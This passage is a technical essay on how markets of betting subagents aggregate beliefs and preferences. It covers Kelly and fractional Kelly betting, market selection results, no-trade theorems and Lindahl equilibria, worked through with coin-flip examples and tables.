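Baker also suggests that a bettor might care about having more money than other agents. This motive fits subagents better than it fits most people, because a subagent's currency is useful only for the influence it gives, and that influence depends on the subagent's share of the total. A subagent that wants to be the most influential one in the distant future has a reason to Kelly bet, provided it trusts its own probabilities.

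### Which subagents keep their wealth

Subagents may not need a reason to maximise the logarithm of their wealth, because if other bettors lose their money, the market will eventually consist of Kelly bettors. Economists have studied this possibility as the market selection hypothesis, the idea that markets transfer wealth to the traders with the most accurate beliefs.

*Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) summarises an early result that Blume and Easley proved in 1992. If all traders follow the same savings rule, those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth eventually hold all the wealth in the market. But if no trader maximises it, the most accurate forecaster may not prosper.

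A subagent with accurate beliefs can still lose out to one with wrong beliefs. Suppose A is right about the coin but has utility c^(2/3), where c is its consumption, so it bets more than a Kelly bettor would. Its only competitor, C, is a Kelly bettor who wrongly thinks the coin is fair. If C owns nearly everything, the price of heads is about 0.5, and A stakes about 54% of its savings on heads. When both save 80% of their wealth each period, A's wealth relative to C's falls by about 5% in a typical flip, and A's share of the total tends to shrink towards zero. If A owns nearly everything instead, the price is about 0.6. A then has no reason to bet, C loses by backing tails, and A tends to keep its lead.

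*Evolution and market behavior with endogenous investment rules* (Bottazzi and Dindo, 2014) shows that outcomes like this are common when traders' bets respond to prices. In some cases, which trader wins depends on who starts rich. In other cases, each trader does better at the prices the other sets, so neither can drive the other out.

Sandroni showed that accurate traders do prosper if traders choose their own savings and are equally patient. In the example, suppose A and C both discount the next period by a factor of 0.8. C still saves 80%, but the bets look so good to A that it saves 89.6%. If A starts poor, it now gains about 6% on C in a typical flip. A divides its savings between the two claims as recklessly as before, but the extra saving more than makes up for this.

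The general argument appears in *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006). Let P_A and P_C be the probabilities that A and C gave to everything that has happened so far. When the two are equally patient and can trade claims on every state, efficient trade requires

u_A′(c_A)/u_C′(c_C) = κ × P_C/P_A,

where u′ is marginal utility, the value of a little more consumption, and κ is a constant. If A's beliefs are more accurate, the right-hand side goes to zero. A can't consume more than the total supply, which is bounded, so its marginal utility can't fall to zero. C's marginal utility must therefore grow without limit, which happens only if its consumption dwindles to nothing. The traders' attitudes to risk affect how fast C vanishes but not whether it does.

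This result depends on markets being complete, meaning that traders can insure against everything. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that traders' utilities can matter again when markets are incomplete. Their survey *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) describes how irrational optimists can push up an asset's price, so that rational traders consume more now, save less and eventually disappear.

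Most models of subagents resemble the 1992 case more than Sandroni's. If subagents only bet their currency and never consume it, they all save everything, so a bold subagent can't make up for reckless bets by saving more. Among equally accurate subagents, selection then favours the Kelly bettors. But selection can't create a Kelly bettor, so if an agent has two subagents and neither is one, it may end up with the less bad of the two.

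When there are a great many subagents, luck becomes a factor. *Market selection in large economies* (Massari, 2019) considers draws from an urn that starts with one red ball and one white. After each draw, the ball goes back in with another of the same colour. One group of traders can see what the urn contains. Each trader in a second group has a fixed belief about the chance of red, and their beliefs cover every value between 0 and 1. If everybody were a Kelly bettor and the second group's wealth started out evenly spread across these beliefs, neither group would gain on the other, because after r reds in n draws the second group's wealth-weighted average belief would be (r + 1)/(n + 2), which is the fraction of red balls in the urn.

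If the traders take more risk than Kelly bettors, the informed group's share of consumption shrinks to zero. Each uninformed trader thinks the market offers many bargains and saves more to exploit them. With utility √c, the informed group's consumption relative to the other group's falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The wealth goes to the traders whose fixed beliefs happen to match the frequency the urn settles at. Sandroni's result doesn't apply here because each trader starts so small that its consumption can grow without limit relative to its starting level.

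Prices still become accurate in Massari's model. After thousands of draws, one more ball barely changes the urn, so the lucky traders' fixed belief is also nearly correct for the next draw. An agent that uses the market only to make forecasts has little reason to mind that its richest subagent was lucky.

### Fairness in a single bet

If A will bet only once, Garrabrant's bargain among possible selves gives it a reason to limit its bet, but the growth and selection arguments do not. In *Local Memes Against Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant calls the growth argument "completely different" from the case for respecting one's epistemic subagents. Garrabrant also suggests that natural selection may have inclined humans towards geometric maximisation because Kelly bettors end up with all the money, but concedes that this argument is far from sound.

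The fairness argument assumes a disagreement point of zero and a separate self for each outcome. It also assumes that A's tails-self has a claim on A's money even if the coin lands heads and the tails-self never exists. The growth argument makes none of these assumptions, because it only compares what different bettors will have after many rounds. However, the fairness argument doesn't require A to reinvest its winnings or to be right about the coin. Demski also suggests that subagents bet this way for the good of their coalition.

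### Many bets of a fixed size

Someone who bargains among possible selves and someone who maximises expected money can disagree completely about a single bet. They may disagree much less about a series of bets whose prizes add up. Suppose that before each of two tosses of a fair coin, an agent chooses between getting $2 if it lands heads and getting $1 if it lands tails. Choosing heads both times maximises expected money.

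The agent has four equally likely possible selves: HH, HT, TH and TT. Suppose each decides a quarter of the time. If each chose its own sequence, the agent would choose heads half the time. But HT and TH can both gain from a deal. HT gets $3 when its own plan is in force and nothing when TH's is, an average of $1.50. If both agree to choose heads twice, each gets $2 whichever of them decides. HH chooses heads twice anyway, so only TT still chooses tails, and the agent chooses heads 75% of the time.

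With more tosses, every self that expects more than a third of them to land heads gains by joining the heads coalition. As the number of tosses grows, these selves hold nearly all the probability, and the agent almost always chooses heads.

However, the deal is a bargain between two selves, and it lowers TT's average payoff from $1 to 50 cents. A Nash bargain among all four selves gives a different figure. If the agent chooses heads a fraction h of the time, the average payoffs are 4h for HH, 1 + h each for HT and TH, and 2(1 − h) for TT. With a disagreement point of zero, the product of these payoffs is largest when h is (1 + √17)/8, or about 64%. The table compares the two procedures for an agent that fixes its plan before the first toss.

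| Number of tosses | Heads chosen, with coalitions | Heads chosen, Nash bargain from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 64% |
| 5 | 81% | 91% |
| 10 | 83% | 99.7% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Both procedures approach what an expected-money maximiser would do, though for the Nash bargain this again depends on the disagreement point. If each self could fall back on having its own plan followed a fair share of the time, the all-tails self would veto raising heads above 50%, however many tosses there were.

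The bargain also depends on the money the agent already has. If the agent counts even $2 of it as part of each self's payoff, the Nash bargain is to choose heads on both tosses. The logarithm is nearly a straight line over changes that are small compared with the total, so for such changes maximising the expected logarithm is almost the same as maximising expected money. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* reports a related experimental result: people's choices fitted a roughly logarithmic utility when gambles multiplied their wealth and a roughly linear one when gambles added to it, as expected if they were maximising growth over time.

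The two sides still disagree about single bets that are large compared with everything the agent has, and about any finite series of bets in which the agent reinvests its winnings. In such a series, Baker's result implies that the expected-money maximiser should stake everything each time. Subagents' bets with one another form a series like this, because what a subagent can stake in one round depends on what it won in the last. Once A or B has won all the money through risk-neutral betting, later evidence can no longer change how far the agent trusts each of them.

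## What changes when subagents bet differently or revise their beliefs?

Market selection can't turn a subagent into a Kelly bettor, so subagents may bet more or less than the Kelly amount, or revise their beliefs before a bet settles. Their wealth then no longer follows Bayes' rule. The deviation is usually easy to calculate, and it sometimes improves the agent's forecasts.

### Bolder and more cautious subagents

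Economists often describe attitudes to risk with the utility function c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where c is consumption and γ is the trader's relative risk aversion, which doesn't change with wealth. A risk-neutral trader has γ = 0, Kelly betting is the limit as γ approaches one, and a trader with γ above one is more cautious than a Kelly bettor. *Price Probabilities* (Massari, 2020) works out the prices when all traders have the same γ, are equally patient, and together consume one unit in each period.

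Each trader buys claims on state s until one more claim is worth exactly the consumption it costs. If trader i consumes w_i now and w_i′ in state s, this means

q(s) w_i^(−γ) = β p_i(s) (w_i′)^(−γ),

where β is the traders' discount factor. The shares must add up to one in every state, which gives

w_i′ = w_i p_i(s)^(1/γ) / Σ_j w_j p_j(s)^(1/γ) and q(s) = β [Σ_i w_i p_i(s)^(1/γ)]^γ.

Dividing each price by their sum converts the prices into probabilities. Suppose A and B start with equal consumption and γ is 2. If we leave out β, a claim on heads costs (½√0.6 + ½√0.1)², or 0.297, and a claim on tails costs (½√0.4 + ½√0.9)², or 0.625. The resulting probability of heads is 0.297/0.922, or about 0.32.

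| γ | Normalised price of heads | A's share to B's after heads | A's share after heads | A's share after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 36 to 1 | 97% | 16% |
| 1 (Kelly) | 0.35 | 6 to 1 | 86% | 31% |
| 2 | 0.32 | 2.45 to 1 | 71% | 40% |
| 5 | 0.30 | 1.43 to 1 | 59% | 46% |

The shares follow Bayes' rule with each probability raised to the power 1/γ. Cautious subagents (γ > 1) therefore make the agent underreact to evidence. With γ = 2, for example, it takes two heads to move the shares as far as one head would under Bayes' rule. Bold subagents (γ < 1) make the agent overreact, and with γ = 0.5 every observation counts twice.

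The weights in this formula are shares of current consumption. For Kelly bettors, these are the same as shares of wealth. For other bettors the two generally differ, although either gives the same answer for A and B when γ is 2. If A and B had equal wealth instead of equal consumption and γ were 0.5, the price of heads would be 0.40.

Storkey, Millin and Geras (2012), in *Isoelastic Agents and Wealth Updates in Machine Learning Markets*, study traders with the same utilities who only bet and never consume. They show that such a trader bets exactly as a Kelly bettor with a different belief would. This "effective belief" is proportional to

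p_i(s)^(1/γ) q(s)^(1−1/γ).

When γ is above one, a trader's effective belief is a geometric blend of the trader's own belief and the price. With γ = 2 and a price of 0.32, A bets like a Kelly bettor who gives heads a probability of 0.46, and B bets like one who gives it 0.19. Wealth then changes by Bayes' rule, with 0.46 and 0.19 as the two hypotheses' probabilities of heads. But these hypotheses are odd because they depend on how wealth is divided between the traders. If B owned nearly everything, the price would be close to 0.1 and A's effective belief would drop to 0.29, even though A had learned nothing about the coin.

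Storkey and colleagues also tested such markets on seven standard classification problems, such as recognising printed letters. Their traders were the 20 decision trees of a random forest, which ordinarily averages its trees' predictions. The researchers drew each trader's γ at random from values above one. The market gave the correct answers a higher probability than the random forest did on all seven problems, and cautious traders generally did better than Kelly bettors. On the letters, switching from Kelly bettors to cautious ones helped more than moving wealth between traders. Random forests were among the best classifiers at the time, but beating them is now mostly of historical interest.

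Wealth in these tests didn't follow Bayes' rule anyway, because the traders spread their money over all the training examples and bet on them at once. This works well when the best forecast blends several traders' forecasts. Suppose A and B are Kelly bettors who each split their money evenly over 100 flips, of which 35 land heads. A ends up with 0.35 × 6/7 + 0.65 × 4/13 of the total money, which is exactly half, so the price stays at the correct 0.35. If they bet on the same flips one after another, A would end up with nearly all the money and the price would approach 0.6.

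### Exponential utility and the logarithmic pool

A trader with exponential utility, −exp(−ax), has constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that it stakes the same number of dollars however rich it is. At its optimum, it holds

x_i(s) = [ln p_i(s) − ln q(s)]/a_i + a constant.

The traders' holdings must add up to the same total in every state, so Σ_i [ln p_i(s) − ln q(s)]/a_i can't vary with s. The price q(s) is therefore proportional to Π_i p_i(s)^(v_i), where v_i = (1/a_i)/Σ_j(1/a_j). This is the logarithmic pool of the traders' beliefs, with the most weight on the least risk-averse traders (those with the smallest a_i).

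In *Representing Aggregate Belief Through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market*, Pennock and Wellman (1997) suggested that markets of traders with constant risk aversion could explain the "expert weights" that other pooling methods assume. In *Machine Learning Markets*, Storkey (2011) showed that changing the utility function can turn a market from a mixture into a product of experts, which multiplies its members' probabilities. *Market Scoring Rules Act As Opinion Pools For Risk-Averse Agents* finds the same kind of product, called a logarithmic pool, when traders with exponential utility trade with a standard kind of automated market maker.

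If A and B are equally averse to risk, they set the price of heads at 0.29 whether they have equal wealth or A has 99% of it. They still win and lose money, but this doesn't affect the next price, so the better forecaster never gains more influence over it. Wealth shares also can't serve as probabilities, because exponential utility lets a trader go into debt. If a is 1 and A and B start with half a unit each, A has 1.42 units after heads and B owes 0.42.

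As γ grows, the price under constant relative risk aversion approaches the same geometric pool. The price of heads falls from 0.32 at γ = 2 to 0.30 at γ = 5, towards a limit of 0.29. The shares also move less as γ grows, and in the limit they don't move at all, so the agent learns nothing.

### Forecasts from prices when γ isn't one

One way to turn prices into probabilities over a series of flips is to divide today's price of a claim on each whole sequence, such as heads then tails, by the total of those prices. Massari proves that the resulting probabilities are consistent over time only if every trader has log utility. For example, if A and B have γ = 2, the probability of heads on the first flip is 0.322 when calculated from claims on one flip and 0.325 when calculated from claims on two.

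The inconsistency arises because the cost of moving a unit of consumption to the next period depends on how much the traders disagree and how wealth is divided between them. At γ = 2, a claim on heads and a claim on tails together cost 0.92β when A and B have equal shares, but β when one of them has all the wealth. For Kelly bettors, the cost is always β.

A trader who treated these figures as its real beliefs could lose money for certain. Massari's example uses two hypotheses that give heads 1/3 and 2/3, and lets γ approach zero. Under the method, a dollar paid on two heads in a row is then worth 33 cents, a dollar paid on three heads is worth 20 cents, and a dollar paid on two heads then a tail is worth 10 cents. Together, the last two claims pay the same as the first. A dealer could sell the trader the first claim for 33 cents, buy the other two from it for 30, and keep the difference.

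If the agent instead divides the prices by their total afresh in each round, its forecasts are consistent for every γ. Massari shows that with γ above one these forecasts never do much worse than Bayes' rule and can do much better. The argument is easiest to follow for two subagents with equal shares and γ = 2. Let a and b be the probabilities that they gave to everything that has happened so far. A Bayesian gave it (a + b)/2. The market's price for the whole sequence, leaving out β, was

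(½√a + ½√b)² = (a + b)/4 + √(ab)/2,

which is at least half the Bayesian figure. The market's forecast for the sequence is this price divided by the price total of each round. With γ = 2 no total is above one, so the division can only raise the forecast. The market's total log loss therefore never exceeds the Bayesian's by more than ln 2, and the division raises the forecast further in every round in which the subagents disagree and both still have something.

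Suppose heads and tails alternate, starting with heads, and the two hypotheses again give heads probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. After each head, the Bayesian favours the second hypothesis and gives the coming tail a probability of only 4/9. The market with γ = 2 shifts less weight to that hypothesis and gives the tail 8/17. On the other flips, both give heads 1/2. After 100 flips, the market has given the actual sequence about 17 times the probability the Bayesian did, and the ratio keeps growing. With γ close to zero, the market gives each of those tails only 1/3, so the probability it gives the sequence keeps shrinking relative to the Bayesian's.

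If one of the hypotheses is true, every γ leads to the truth at a comparable rate. The unlimited advantage over Bayes' rule is possible only if all the hypotheses are wrong and the evidence never permanently favors one of them. For two fixed hypotheses about a coin, this generally means they must be equally far from the truth. If the coin lands heads 35% of the time, A's belief is closer to the truth than B's. A cautious market in Massari's economy then also concentrates on A, only more slowly, and its price still ends up at 0.6.

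A cautious market's forecast is also not always an average of its members' beliefs. In another of Massari's examples, two traders disagree about which of two outcomes is likelier, but both assign a third outcome a probability of 0.2. With γ = 2, the market's probability for that third outcome is about 0.21.

### Fractional Kelly betting

Gamblers who find Kelly stakes frightening often bet a fixed fraction λ of them. *Optimal Betting* (2025) derives this practice from the growth rate and variance of the bettor's wealth. If A bets half its Kelly stake at even money, it keeps about three quarters of its growth rate and its log wealth swings half as much.

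Beygelzimer and colleagues offer another justification, based on what the bettor believes. If the bettor's probability is p and the price is q, then

λ(p − q)/(1 − q) = (p′ − q)/(1 − q), where p′ = λp + (1 − λ)q.

A bettor who stakes a fraction λ of the Kelly amount makes the same bet as a full Kelly bettor whose belief has moved part of the way to the price. At half Kelly and even money, A stakes 10% of its wealth, the same as a full Kelly bettor who gives heads a probability of 0.55. Betting this way makes sense if A thinks the price contains information. If A's belief is based on 20 observed flips and A thinks the market's belief is based on 80 others, the natural λ is 20/(20 + 80), or 0.2.

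The price is still an average of the original beliefs, but each belief now has a weight proportional to λ_i w_i. If only A halves its stakes, the price of heads falls from 0.35 to 0.27. If both halve them, it stays at 0.35, and each subagent's new share is

(1 − λ) × its old share + λ × its share under Bayes' rule.

After heads, A has 68% of the money instead of 86%.

Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated their simulation of 100 bettors with everyone staking 0.2 of the Kelly amount. The price now closely followed a discounted frequency of the event, instead of settling down along with the overall frequency. Each outcome counted 0.96 times as much as the one after it, so an outcome 17 rounds old had half the weight of the latest. They chose 0.96 by hand to fit the curve. After 150 rounds, wealth was spread more evenly among the bettors than the Bayesian posterior would be, and no posterior based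 on fewer observations matched the wealth distribution exactly.

By the update formula, the price rises by λV/q after heads, where V is the wealth-weighted variance of the subagents' beliefs. Under full Kelly betting, wealth gathers around one belief, so V shrinks and later flips move the price less. With fractional Kelly, wealth stays spread out, so recent flips continue to move the price. This is a defect if the coin's bias is fixed, but could be useful if it drifts.

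A subagent also has to choose λ. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest treating oneself and the market as two experts and shifting weight towards whichever forecasts better. A could set half its money aside and bet the other half by the full Kelly rule, without moving money between the two. If A's forecasts are poor, the betting half shrinks and A's effective λ falls, but A can't lose more than half its money. If they are good, A ends up with at least half of what full Kelly betting would have earned. Beygelzimer and colleagues also mention an online prediction contest in which the plain average of the entries beat 99.7% of the participants, which suggests that most people should choose a low λ.

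### Why caution can keep both subagents in the market

Under full Kelly betting, only the subagent closest to the truth keeps its wealth, even if a blend of the subagents' beliefs would forecast better. *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Kets, Pennock and colleagues, 2014) finds that smaller bets can prevent this. In one simulation, two traders gave an event probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8 when its true probability was 0.6. With full Kelly betting, the second trader took all the wealth and the price went to 0.8. When both bet a hundredth of the Kelly amount, the price averaged 0.6 in the long run, so the first trader kept about 40% of the wealth and the second about 60%. Both also survived when they bet many larger fractions of the Kelly amount, and traders with a γ of 20 behaved almost exactly like those who bet a hundredth of it.

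When the price is below the true probability, people who bet on the event make money on average, which pushes the price up. When the price is above the true probability, their opponents make money on average and push it down. This is true of bets of any size, but whether a trader survives depends on the average growth of its log wealth. Average profit and average log growth are almost the same for small bets, but a trader making large bets can have a positive average profit and still go broke.

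With the coin that lands heads 35% of the time, this may take only a little caution. Suppose A already has nearly all the money, so that the price is close to 0.6. If B bets the full Kelly amount, its wealth shrinks by about 10% in a typical flip. If B bets four fifths of that amount, its wealth grows by about 7% instead. B breaks even at about nine tenths. A recovers in the same way when B is rich. Two subagents that both bet a little less than Kelly would therefore avoid the outcome in which the price starts at the correct value of 0.35 and drifts to 0.6.

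In Massari's economy, by contrast, caution only delays B's ruin. A trader with γ above one that sees many bargains feels richer, so it saves less and consumes what it would have gained from the bets. The traders in Kets and colleagues' model, like the subagents in most models, never consume, so they keep those gains.

Kets and colleagues proved that if the truth lies outside the range of two traders' beliefs, only the trader whose belief is closer to it survives. They conjectured, but did not prove, that the average price approaches the truth as bets become tiny. Dindo and Massari (2020) proved a similar result in *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies*. Their traders believe a blend (1 − α) × price + α × own view. With log utility, this is fractional Kelly betting. No trader can forecast better than the price in the long run, and a trader who survives must do equally well, so a survivor's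 blend has the same average divergence from the truth as the price. But divergence is convex, so as long as the price and the survivor's own view keep differing, the blend's divergence is less than the weighted average of theirs. The price must therefore be more accurate than the survivor's own view.

They also prove that if traders with views on both sides of the truth rely more and more on the price, the price's average divergence from the truth approaches zero, so trusting the market helps make its price accurate. But the learning is slow. If A and B stake a hundredth of the Kelly amount, the first head raises the price only from 0.350 to 0.352, and if A had been right, the agent would take far longer to find out.

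### Revising a forecast while bets are open

So far every subagent has settled its bets before forming a new belief. But forecasters of elections and sports matches revise their probabilities many times before the result. Beuoy follows two forecasters, Bob and Alice, through a basketball game. They start with $50 each, and at the start of every quarter they make Kelly bets with each other on whether the home team will win.

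| Start of quarter | Bob's forecast | Alice's forecast | Price | Value of Bob's holdings | Value of Alice's holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 50% | 65% | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| Second | 50% | 50% | 50% | $45.05 | $54.95 |
| Third | 50% | 80% | 66% | $45.05 | $54.95 |
| Fourth | 80% | 80% | 80% | $40.55 | $59.45 |

After their first bet, Bob will have $61.54 if the home team wins and $28.57 if it loses. A quarter later, they both think the chances are even. At even odds, Bob's position is worth $45.05, the average of the two amounts, and they trade until neither's money depends on who wins. In the third quarter, Alice raises her forecast to 80% and Bob doesn't, so he bets against the home team. By the time he adopts her forecast, he has lost another $4.50. They now agree, so their bets cancel, and Bob ends with 41% of the money whoever wins.

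Bob and Alice each forecast 80% twice and 50% twice, so they tie on standard scores such as average log loss and average Brier score (the squared error of a probability forecast). Alice does better in the betting contest because she reached each new forecast a quarter before Bob.

Open bets complicate the price. Suppose Bob had lowered his forecast only to 60% after the first quarter, while Alice stayed at 50%. Bob has $28.57 in cash and Alice $71.43, and Alice owes Bob $32.97 if the home team wins. Weighting their forecasts by cash would give a price of 52.9%, and weighting them by their original $50 would give 55%. The actual price is 54.7%. The right weights are the current values of their holdings, which themselves depend on the price. With cash b_i and claims z_i that pay if the home team wins, and total cash of one, Beuoy's solution is

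q = Σ_i p_i b_i / (1 − Σ_i p_i z_i).

Beuoy describes the drop in Bob's share from 50% to 45% as a Bayesian update, but the final result is not yet known at that point. The calculation is Jeffrey's rule. Bob's share would be 61.5% if the home team won and 28.6% if it lost, and his new share is the average of these, weighted by the market's new probabilities. This can differ from a Bayesian update on the quarter itself. Suppose Bob and Alice had both given a poor first quarter a probability of 40%, but Bob thought it would lower the team's chances from 80% to 50%, while Alice thought it would make no difference. If the quarter is poor, a Bayesian has no reason to favor either of them, because both gave it the same probability. Bob still loses $4.95. To avoid this, they would have to bet on the quarter as well as on the game.

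Beuoy also applied the standard scores to the simulated games described earlier and added two more kinds of faulty model. The table shows how often each method ranked the correct model best.

| Correct model's chance of winning a point | Faulty model | Betting | Average log loss | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Always 53% | 55.1% | 49.9% | 49.9% |
| 53% | Always 50% | 76.3% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
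| 50% | Overreacts to the last 10 points | 96.0% | 73.1% | 80.2% |
| 50% | Drifts at random | 74.4% | 57.6% | 58.3% |

Betting was best at detecting models that changed their forecasts for no good reason, since such a model keeps buying claims at high prices and selling them at low ones. It did worse than the other scores when the faulty model was steady but too pessimistic. When Beuoy compared 110 pairs of steady models, betting was the most accurate method for 50 pairs after one game, and the other scores were more accurate for 46. After five games in which the models kept their winnings, betting was the most accurate for 98 pairs and less accurate than the other scores for 11. After 50 games it was less accurate for only two pairs, though it tied for 47.

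### Subagents who learn everything from the price

If it is sensible for a subagent to move its belief part of the way towards the price, it may also be sensible to move it all the way. A's willingness to bet on heads is evidence for heads, and B could take it into account. Milgrom and Stokey (1982) prove in *Information, trade and common knowledge* that traders who always reason like this never bet on the basis of private information.

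Suppose traders have already made every trade that would benefit them all, and they agree on how to interpret new evidence. Each trader then learns something privately. If it is common knowledge that everyone would accept a certain trade, strictly risk-averse traders don't make it. Otherwise they could all have gained by agreeing beforehand to make that trade whenever such a situation arose, and no such gains were left.

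In their example, two risk-neutral traders consider an even-money bet, and a hidden number from 1 to 5 affects each trader's chance of winning. The number is 3. Trader 1 knows only that it is 3 or 4, and trader 2 knows only that it is 2 or 3. Each thinks it has a two-thirds chance of winning, so naive traders would bet. But trader 2 would refuse if the number were 1, because it would know it was likely to lose. So if trader 1 had learned that the number was 1 or 2, and trader 2 accepted, the number would have to be 2, which is bad for trader 1. Trader 1 would therefore refuse, and by similar reasoning trader 2 would refuse on learning that the number was 4 or 5. Both can accept only if the number is 3, and then the bet is exactly fair. Even slightly risk-averse traders would turn it down.

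The theorem doesn't rule out a first round of bets between A and B if they simply started with different opinions. They haven't yet made the trades that would benefit both, and neither needs to think that the other knows something it doesn't. But if their beliefs differ because they have seen different evidence about the same coin, and each knows this, their bets are harder to justify.

In fractional Kelly betting, subagents who trust the price completely have λ = 0. Each adopts the price as its own belief, so nobody bets at any price, and wealth shares stay the same however the coin lands. The price formula becomes zero divided by zero, and Dindo and Massari exclude this case because the equilibrium is indeterminate.

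Prices might still reflect what the subagents know. Milgrom and Stokey prove that when the market reopens after traders receive private information, there is an equilibrium in which the change in prices reveals all of that information, although nobody trades. They leave open how information gets into prices if informed traders don't act on it. Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow’s Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that assuming rational expectations removes the need for an answer, because it means every trader can already calculate the equilibrium price. Even if this equilibrium came about, the agent would have a better forecast but no new evidence about which subagent to trust.

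The problem arises only when subagents can reason about one another, and the more they learn that way, the less we can tell from their wealth who was right. It doesn't arise for hypotheses in a Bayesian mixture, because each hypothesis is a fixed set of probabilities that doesn't depend on the others' predictions.

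## What happens when subagents want different things and share one action?

So far each subagent has kept its own winnings. After heads, A owned 6/7 of the money and B owned 1/7, and neither was affected by what the other bought. But most of what an agent does affects all its subagents. If the agent moves to the coast, the subagent that wanted to stay in the city moves too. Economists call something a public good if everyone can have it at once and nobody can be shut out, as with street lighting. An agent's action is a public good for its subagents, even if some of them would rather do without it.

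### Three actions

Suppose A and B now agree about the facts but want different things. Action a gives A a utility of 1 and B nothing, action b does the reverse, and action c gives each of them 0.7. If they fail to agree on what to do, both get nothing. They have equal wealth shares, and the agent can mix actions by dividing its time or drawing lots.

In the simplest market, each subagent buys control of the agent for a share of time proportional to its wealth and uses that time as it likes. A spends its half on a, B spends its half on b, and each gets 0.5. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant note in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way, splitting the money among moral theories in proportion to their confidence in each.

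Nash bargaining picks c, which gives each subagent 0.7. The product of their utilities is then 0.49, compared with 0.25 when they split control, and no mixture gives a higher product. Both subagents prefer c to the split, but neither will switch to it alone. If A alone switches its half of the time from a to c, A's utility falls from 0.5 to 0.35 and B's rises from 0.5 to 0.85.

*The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem* (Fain, Goel and Munagala, 2016) describes the same failure among residents who vote on how to spend part of a city's budget. Half of the residents value one project at 3/5, the other half value a second project at 3/5, and everyone values a third at 2/5. If each resident directs an equal share of the money, the third project gets nothing, though everyone would be better off if it got some.

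### Personal prices

In a market for private goods, everyone faces the same prices and buys different amounts. The economist Erik Lindahl proposed roughly the reverse for public goods in 1919, with everyone getting the same amount and paying a different price. Duncan Foley turned the idea into a formal equilibrium in 1970.

Let t(x) be the share of the agent's time that goes to action x, and let π_i(x) be the price that subagent i pays per unit of x. Kroer and Peters (2025), in *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps*, define a Lindahl equilibrium by three conditions:

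- Every subagent can afford the whole plan, so Σ_x π_i(x) t(x) ≤ w_i.
- No other plan that a subagent can afford would give it more utility.
- For each action, the subagents' prices add up to at most 1, and to exactly 1 if the agent uses that action.

The last condition describes a producer who needs one unit of currency to supply one unit of any action.

In the example, A and B each pay 0.5 for c. A's price for a is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, and its price for b is zero. With 0.5 to spend, A can afford c all the time or a for 70% of the time. Both are worth 0.7 to A, and it can't afford anything better. B's prices are the same with a and b swapped, so B can't afford anything better than c either. Together they pay 1 for c, which covers its cost, while a or b would raise only about 0.71. The agent therefore does c all the time.

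### When a Lindahl equilibrium is a Nash bargain

These prices come from a general rule. Let U_i = Σ_x t(x) u_i(x) be subagent i's utility from the whole plan. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2020), in *Funding Public Projects*, start from the plan that maximises the weighted Nash product, or equivalently Σ_i w_i ln U_i. At the maximum,

Σ_i w_i u_i(x)/U_i ≤ 1, with equality if t(x) > 0.

Each term of this sum can serve as a price:

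π_i(x) = w_i u_i(x)/U_i.

The producer's condition then holds automatically. Each subagent also gets the same utility, U_i/w_i, per unit of currency spent on any action it values, so it can't improve on a plan that uses up its budget. Fain and colleagues also prove the converse, so with equal budgets the Lindahl equilibrium coincides with the Nash solution if utilities are linear or, more generally, homogeneous of degree one. Kroer and Peters state the linear case for unequal budgets, which become the bargaining weights.

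This is the same condition on utilities as in the theorem for private goods. In the coin example, suppose A and B share one bankroll and neither owns a separate share of the winnings. Each values the bankroll at its geometric expectation, which is a Cobb–Douglas utility. Fain and colleagues show that for such utilities, the Lindahl equilibrium is the average of what each party would choose alone. A would put 60% of the money on heads and B would put 10%, so the agent puts 35% on heads and 65% on tails. At even money, this is equivalent to staking 30% on tails, as Marge did. The agent makes the same first bet whether its subagents own the winnings separately or together. But when they own the winnings together, no money passes between A and B after the flip, so the bet doesn't change their influence on the next one.

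The theorem also fails if an action has a limit. Suppose A and B have equal budgets and eight free hours to fill. A wants to swim, but the pool is open for only two hours, and A values an hour's walk at a tenth of an hour's swim. B only wants to read. At the Lindahl equilibrium, the agent swims for two hours, walks for two and reads for four. Under the Nash bargain, it swims for two hours and reads for six. A already gets most of its possible utility from swimming, so an extra hour of reading raises B's utility by a larger percentage than an hour of walking raises A's. Kroer and Peters point out that the same thing happens when donors pool their money and a favourite charity has limited room for more funding. They find a different optimisation problem that gives the Lindahl equilibrium even with limits.

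### One choice by lottery

If the agent acts only once, t(x) must be the probability of an action instead of a share of time. *Pseudo Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2025) studies this case and finds that there is usually more than one equilibrium. The Nash bargain is always one of them.

For example, let A's prices be 1 for a, 0.3 for c and 0 for b, and let B's be 0 for a, 0.7 for c and 1 for b. The two prices for each action then add up to 1. In the lottery's equilibrium, the agent does c with probability 5/7 and a with probability 2/7, which gives A about 0.79 and B 0.50. At a price of 0.3, c is such good value for A that it would like to buy 1.67 units. The model with shares of time allows A to plan for that much, so these prices can't be an equilibrium there. In a lottery, A can't buy a probability greater than 1, so it uses its leftover currency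 to exchange some of its chance of c for a chance of a.

*Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2020) proves that when two parties are equally rich, the equilibria are exactly the efficient outcomes that give each party at least what it would expect if a coin toss decided who dictates. Here, those are the efficient outcomes in which A and B both get at least 0.5. The paper also shows that each equilibrium is a Nash bargain from some disagreement point. The equilibrium above is the bargain A and B would strike if, without an agreement, A would get 0.57 and B nothing. A market for lotteries therefore does not settle what each party gets if the talks fail, which was also a problem for the bargain between possible selves.

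Each subagent has only one equilibrium payoff if every action is either ideal or worthless to each of them. This condition rules out compromises like c, which both subagents like but neither likes best.

### The agent as a Kelly investor

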